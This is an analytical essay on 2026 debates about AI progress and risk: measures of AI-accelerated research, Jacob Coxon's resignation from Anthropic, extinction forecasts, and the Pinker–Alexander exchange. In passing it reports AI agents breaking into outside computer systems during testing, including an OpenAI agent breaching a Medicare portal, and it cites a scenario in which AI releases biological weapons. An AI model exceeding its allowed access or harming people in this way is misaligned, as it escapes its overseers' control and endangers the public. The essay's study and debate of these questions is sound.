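These estimates come from real work and allow a rough comparison with METR's method. If the two October rates apply to the middle of each range, a logistic curve through them gives a 50 per cent horizon of a little over two hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about a quarter of an hour. Two points are weak support for a curve, but the result is close to Naam's 16 minutes and far below the horizons people infer from tests.

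Agents completed 79 per cent of the assignments to monitor a training run, but only 25 per cent of those to write code for running finished models. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If a third of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were that kind of coding, the overall success rate would be 43 per cent. If monitoring grew to two thirds of the tasks, the rate would rise to 61 per cent even though the agents had not improved. The success rate could also understate improvement if researchers give better agents harder tasks.

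OpenAI's researchers valued the agents' help. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* cautions that such measures of activity do not establish that science is moving faster. OpenAI's data on its models suggest only a modest change in pace. On the company's version of Epoch's index, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

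| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI on itself |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by | Outside researchers | The company |
| Index | Anthropic's version | OpenAI's version |
| Compared with | Anthropic's own earlier pace | Epoch's estimate since late 2024 |
| Increase in pace | 90% | 17% |

The two increases are compatible because they come from different comparisons. If the best AI in the industry improves by 14 points a year, a company that gains only 10 points a year falls behind. If the company then gains 19 points in the year it catches up, its own pace has risen by 90 per cent, though the best AI is improving no faster than before. Naam thinks that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration was catching up of this kind. OpenAI says that its models score better on its own version of the index than on the original, so even the increase of 17 per cent may be too high.

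OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for another measure, how well the company's models predict the next piece of an unfamiliar text before further training teaches them to be useful. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributed the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that prediction had hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI's progress therefore accelerated slightly or steeply depending on the measure, and the steeper result is not good evidence that AI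 caused the acceleration.

### What outsiders would need to see

A claim that AI progress has doubled needs a consistent measure. To repeat the analysis, outsiders would need the list of tests in the index, chosen before the results came in, and the scores and training dates of every model, including unreleased ones. Epoch AI does a similar analysis with public scores, so it can't include models that companies keep to themselves. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several possible curves to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models.

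To attribute the acceleration to AI, outsiders would also need the company's spending, staff numbers and computing power over the same period, to see how much of the progress those explain. Experiments would be better evidence. A company could randomly allow AI help on some research projects and not on others, as METR did with the developers. This would mean giving up some research progress, and OpenAI has an idea of how much. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If a company believes answers like that, it will be reluctant to take the agents away, even for a small trial.

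Some of this evidence would help competitors, so there are reasonable alternatives to publishing all of it. A second group of evaluators could examine the same records in confidence and reach its own conclusion without seeing METR's. Legislators could also demand the unredacted report. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. That would make it easier to compare companies if the law also specified the measures, since two companies have already given figures that can't be directly compared.

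An easier check would use forecasts. Anthropic showed METR its predictions of how a future model would score. METR could keep such predictions private and publish them after the model is released, when they would be of little use to a competitor. If Anthropic and METR understand why progress has accelerated, their predictions should be more accurate than an extrapolation of the older trend, and anyone could check whether they were.

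## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the argument that followed

Few people outside the field read surveys of AI researchers, the results of forecasting tournaments or METR's reports. In September 2026 the claim that AI might kill everyone reached a much larger audience when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. His warning was not new, so novelty cannot explain why so many people listened.

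### From a resignation to the White House

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during testing. On 8 September Coxon, who had spent three years at the two companies, posted on X that neither was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

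Coxon's central claim was that the developers themselves "earnestly believe" AI might kill everyone before 2030, according to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He said many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but carried on because they expected somebody less careful to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not take on everyone's behalf. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

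Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as adding that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

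According to a Bloomberg article carried by the Greek site Insider.gr, Sam Altman soon told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, and on 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate models. Senator Bernie Sanders had already sided with Coxon. By the end of the month, he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place.

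The White House chose a milder course. At the end of September, President Trump met the heads of the main AI companies, who promised to regulate themselves. This left the companies in charge of a decision that Coxon had said they should not make alone. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists other news from about the same time, including a leaked disagreement over AI policy between Trump's aides David Sacks and Susie Wiles, and an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

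### Why this warning travelled so far

Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014 that AI could be dangerous, and Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Well-known researchers had also left both companies over safety before. Marketplace noted in October that people in San Francisco's AI circles had been discussing these risks for years.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) suggests that earlier warnings and similar resignations had not spread because the public was paying less attention to AI. He thinks attention grew during 2026, as people heard about the agents' break-ins and OpenAI's results in mathematics. Such an explanation is easy to give after a story has spread. A rise in public attention before 8 September would be evidence for it, but Lambert has only his impression that there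 was one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the break-ins had received little attention. Newspapers report hacks every day, and this one had done no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is a visceral idea. They add that the muted reaction had frustrated people in AI safety, who were eager to amplify the next newsworthy event. Many readers were also shocked to learn that executives who think AI could kill everyone are still racing to build it.

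The contrast between the break-ins and the resignation is the best evidence anyone has offered, because the public heard about both within a few weeks and responded very differently. But a visceral claim cannot have been enough on its own, since the book made one a year earlier without the same effect. The heads of three AI companies had also acknowledged a risk of extinction in 2023, but in a sentence with no number or date. Hubinger gave both and admitted that his employer had no plan.

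Another explanation, given by Torres (2026) in *AI Safety, Explained*, is that the attention came from "what appears to be a coordinated effort" by "TESCREAL folks". Torres uses this name for people who share a Silicon Valley worldview in which technology leads to a utopia of digital posthumans. As evidence, Torres links to an article in *The Wall Street Journal* and provides some screenshots.

Lambert accepts part of this. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert also suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups to amplify his posts. He calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign, because nobody involved expected the posts to spread so far. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think the community's response looked planned only because it was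 so unanimous.

Someone who quits in order to warn the public has an obvious reason to call a newspaper first, so the exclusive is poor evidence of a coordinated campaign. Messages showing that several groups had agreed on a plan beforehand would be better evidence, but Torres does not produce any. Even a proven campaign would explain only how the story started, not its reach, because other groups had campaigned about extinction for years without ever reaching 100 million people in a night.

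### Marketing, sincerity and error

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. Andrew Ng, who had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, repeated the charge in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025). He wrote that companies had pushed governments to regulate competitors heavily, including those that release their models openly, and that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors. The charge became more persuasive in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

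Breakthrough Journal describes a different suspicion, that the companies called for a slower pace to spend less on a race none of them could win. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that they talk about danger to attract investors. A critic who treats warnings, calls for regulation and calls to slow down all as proof of a commercial motive should say what an honest company would have done differently.

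Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and are more frightened in private, the opposite of what one would expect if the fears were marketing. Outsiders cannot check what he heard in private, but his own conduct supports him. He attacked both of his employers by name, said he was leaving the industry, and raised the possibility of a ban that would hurt them both. Hubinger's reply would also be poor marketing for a company about to sell shares.

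The charge is stronger against companies than against individuals. Coxon can be sincere while a company benefits from the impression that its product could end the world. Companies also choose which of their employees' fears to publicise and which laws to support. Their lobbying is better evidence about the charge than their employees' sincerity, though that evidence is mixed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, but that autumn he backed out of giving another $25 million.

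Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the public debated only whether the danger was real or the people describing it were lying. They think the warnings are sincere but wrong, and that such warnings make AI less safe by distracting from better-grounded risks.

Lambert suggests how sincere experts could go wrong. He says that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress. Many of them bet on AI early and were repeatedly proved right, which may have made them too confident about what comes next. He expects AI to help with AI research, but much less than they think, because people will still have to allocate resources and AI will remain weak at intuition and creativity. METR's November report, published after he wrote this, is some evidence against him because it found that Anthropic's progress on well-specified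 tests had about doubled. It leaves open whether AI can take over work that is hard to specify.

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, dismisses the danger without doubting the technology. He has argued that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. But in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, he calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people take from science fiction, and ranks it with a landing by hostile aliens. The comparison leaves out the main reason people worry about AI, which is that companies are spending enormous sums to build it. The many films about AI destroying humanity are also no evidence about whether it could happen.

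*Breakthrough Journal* published a more careful version of the case by two writers who say they have no expertise in AI but have spent years examining apocalyptic claims about the environment. They want people to study catastrophes instead of arguing about extinction. They cite a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. They are right that extinction is a poor threshold for safety policy, because the risk of a war that killed hundreds of millions would still be a reason to keep AI away from nuclear weapons.

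They are less persuasive when they call misalignment an "incoherent" idea. They object that people call a model misaligned both when it follows instructions to make a weapon and when it breaks instructions to solve a problem, and that humanity has no single will for a machine to follow. Both objections show that "misalignment" needs a clearer definition. But nobody wants a robot to dump dirt so that it can clean it up again, and engineers can study that failure without first settling what humanity wants.

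They also say that every prominent incident happened in tests designed to push models to their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. That is a good reason not to infer imminent disaster from the tests. It is less reassuring about future systems, because a company has to test a model before it can know which safeguards are reasonable.

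Zack Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, goes further and argues that the companies' fixation on a "machine god" is making ordinary security worse. An OpenAI agent had breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and he thinks such mundane dangers deserve attention. The breach shows that ordinary security failed. To show that fear of superintelligence was the cause, Korman would need evidence that people working on the distant risk neglected the near one, since a company in a hurry might neglect both.

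### Who counts as an expert

A writer in *Prospect* was dismayed that journalists had hardly questioned why Coxon and Hubinger should know the probability of extinction. Most assumed that people who make a technology know best what it will do. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight*, the presenter's only reply was "Wow. Oh my god."

The linguist Emily Bender made a related complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks reporters too readily believe the industry's enthusiasts and alarmists, and ignore critics or introduce them as token sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that if governments respond by regulating a "future fantasy", they will lose sight of where power lies and neglect the technology they already have.

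Writers even described Hubinger's job differently depending on their view of him. *Prospect* suggested that he and Coxon might be "mere foot soldiers", while Stanciuc called him a serving executive and the person responsible for the work. He leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, so he has real authority on some questions and little on others.

He is as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning a superintelligence, and his admission that it has none is more informative than his estimate of the chance of extinction. That estimate also depends on how governments would respond, what a machine could do in the physical world and how hard it would be to kill everyone. Research on alignment gives him no special knowledge of these things.

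Forecasters who had considered such questions gave much lower estimates. Insider.gr reports the Forecasting Research Institute's overall median estimates, from late spring 2026, for a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

Hubinger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die by 2036 is therefore at least five times the median expert's estimate for a smaller disaster over a much longer period. These forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and nobody has shown that they are good at estimating the risk of catastrophe. But viewers who heard only from Hubinger and Hinton would not have known how far their estimates were from those of many other informed people.

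Some people who distrust the AI industry still think the danger is real. Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. No leader at Meta had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with Wang's main point but noted that he had not offered to slow down. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models at once, and said public debate should "stop taking its cues from the AI industry". Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist who is no more an expert on superintelligence than Hubinger is on extinction, also distrusted the companies but wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming at all.

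Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, sympathises with ordinary readers, who find intelligent people on both sides. Hearing from more kinds of expert, as Bender asks, would give readers a fairer picture of the disagreement, but they still would not know whom to believe, which is why people on both sides went back to old predictions.

### Pinker, Alexander and who has been right

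The psychologist Steven Pinker is one of the best-known critics of the extinction claim. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him calling the discussions "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and "real AI", and objecting that people who worry about AI pile one dubious assumption on another. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate.

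In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate six days later because he thinks such debates reward quick put-downs and depend on who is in the audience. Alexander had accused him of spreading personal attacks, such as the suggestion that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker denied this and apologised for any offence. He still called most of the scenarios "preposterous", saying that attacking an idea is not the same as attacking the person who holds it.

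Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese report on the letter. He takes biological terrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering backed by independent oversight and legal accountability.

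His main argument against superintelligence is that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through people to machines. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander replied in an open letter of his own that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that his case does not depend on a more precise definition. He wrote that Pinker's reasoning would also prevent anyone from calling a cruise ship bigger than a person, because objects can be long, heavy or wide. Words like "bigger" are vague in close cases but clear in extreme ones. He also cited research in which a single factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering.

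Alexander then turned to Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had argued by e-mail about whether larger language models would overcome the failures of GPT-3. Aaronson (2022), in *scott aaronson and steven pinker debate ai scaling*, recalls that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 could fail to add one trophy to two. Alexander expected later versions to manage such problems, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". Alexander concludes that Pinker has treated each generation's level as a likely ceiling ever since GPT-2.

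Alexander chose which of Pinker's statements to quote, so this is hardly a neutral score, and "exponentially" is too vague to judge. But Alexander was clearly right about the pace of progress and Pinker was wrong, as Pinker partly concedes. Alexander's success also supports his reasoning, because he had explained in advance why larger models would improve.

It counts for much less on the question of extinction. The single factor shows that models good at one kind of test tend to be good at others, but the tests don't address the other half of Pinker's argument. A brilliant machine trying to design a new disease might still have to wait for experiments to finish. How much that delay would protect people depends on how many experiments the machine needs and who would notice them. The two men's records on chatbots don't help answer those questions.

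Pinker (2026) published his longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. He opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which the AI releases biological weapons, then notes that 2027, the year the scenario had given as most likely, was about six weeks away. The passage he quotes puts the killing in 2030, though readers could easily take 2027 as the predicted date of extinction. He also reports Alexander's probability of extinction as between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points", much the same complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor make about p(doom).

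Robbins, writing in the voice of the novelist, says the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. They do agree on more than their tone suggests, but Robbins leaves out a large difference. Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, while Pinker's remedies would let companies continue at full speed as long as they were careful.

The commentator Richard Hanania suggests judging predictions about AI's abilities separately from predictions about its effects. He writes that AI has improved very quickly, as some people predicted, but has not transformed the world, at least so far. He asks where the economic growth and the lost jobs are. Programming is a partial exception, since Singal reports that a large and growing share of programmers now supervise agents that write the code. For the economy as a whole, Hanania's distinction is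 a fair warning against trusting forecasters on everything because they were right about how fast AI would improve. But the lack of an economic boom is only weak evidence about the risk of extinction, because the scenarios people fear depend on what a few very advanced systems could do.

### Concern without salience

Many people say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask, and most of the American voters surveyed in 2023 endorsed the extinction statement. But AI has low salience, meaning that people rank it low as an issue when nobody prompts them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which about half a per cent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They suspect that most of those people are thinking of a local concern, such as a new data centre.

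The two results are compatible, because a person can sincerely agree that AI might be catastrophic and then vote based on the price of food. Campaigners who quote the first kind of poll therefore overstate how much pressure politicians feel, and sceptics who quote the second cannot conclude that the public thinks AI is safe. The number of people Coxon's posts reached does not measure how many of them cared a month later. Gallup's question could measure this if it is repeated in the same words, because it does not prompt people to think about AI.

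Governments can ignore a warning that experts accept when the risk gets little public attention. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that in 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. The panel estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. At least 11 panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemics since 2009, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations, even after Covid. Voters seem to reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation before it.

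Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments also spend far too little on protecting society from the harms AI could worsen, and they understand why people who see this give stronger warnings. But they doubt that talk of extinction will produce better policy. The pandemic example supports them only in part, because it shows that sober, well-evidenced reports can fail, which persuades other people to try more alarming ones.

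### A bigger tent

Some people in AI safety want to use this brief attention to build a much larger movement. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field has excluded the public by design. For years, researchers, executives and policymakers settled matters among themselves through long blog posts and private meetings, and saw little reason to explain AGI to people who do not draft policy. A "big tent" would admit anyone who wants AI slowed or regulated, whether they fear extinction, unemployment or a data centre near their home. The article argues that established advocates may have to give up some control of their message to gain that support.

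A broad coalition is attractive when so few people rank AI first, because it can combine worries that are each too small to make a legislature act. One was already forming in the autumn. Sanders called for a pause, a ban on superintelligence and a national moratorium on data centres all at once. At a picnic that *Marketplace* attended in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, one researcher said there were plenty of reasons to slow down "without even talking about the end of the world", while another guest had decided to spend the rest of his life trying to stop AI from killing everyone.

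People who worry mainly about extinction could lose control of what the movement demands. A moratorium on data centres would please neighbours who dislike the noise, but it might only move construction abroad and would not help align AI. Politicians could satisfy most of the movement by funding retraining for workers, without doing anything about the race between AI companies. Critics such as Stilgoe might not want to join, since they regard talk of extinction as a distraction from the harms they want governments to address.

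Worried researchers who quit could also lose their influence inside the companies. Alexander supports a global pause, but he opposes a strategy he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), in which companies stop building AI and employees quit, regardless of what rivals do. He thinks a pause probably won't happen, and that safety will then depend on companies that take alignment seriously and on staff who stayed. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue, and that quitting in public "obviously works".

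Coxon's resignation supports Zvi if "works" means getting attention. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on how bad things would be without a pause. Suppose, for illustration, that public resignations and protests raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 20 per cent, and that humanity has a 95 per cent chance of surviving if there is a pause. Without a pause, survival is somewhat less likely if the most careful people have left the companies.

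| Chance of survival without a pause | Overall, if careful staff stay quietly | Overall, if they quit and campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 70% if they stay, 60% if they leave | 72.5% | 67% |
| 20% if they stay, 15% if they leave | 27.5% | 31% |

In the first row, the campaign does more harm than good even though it doubles the chance of a pause. In the second, it helps because there is less to lose inside the companies. Alexander and Zvi could therefore agree about everything Coxon achieved and still give opposite advice to the next worried researcher.
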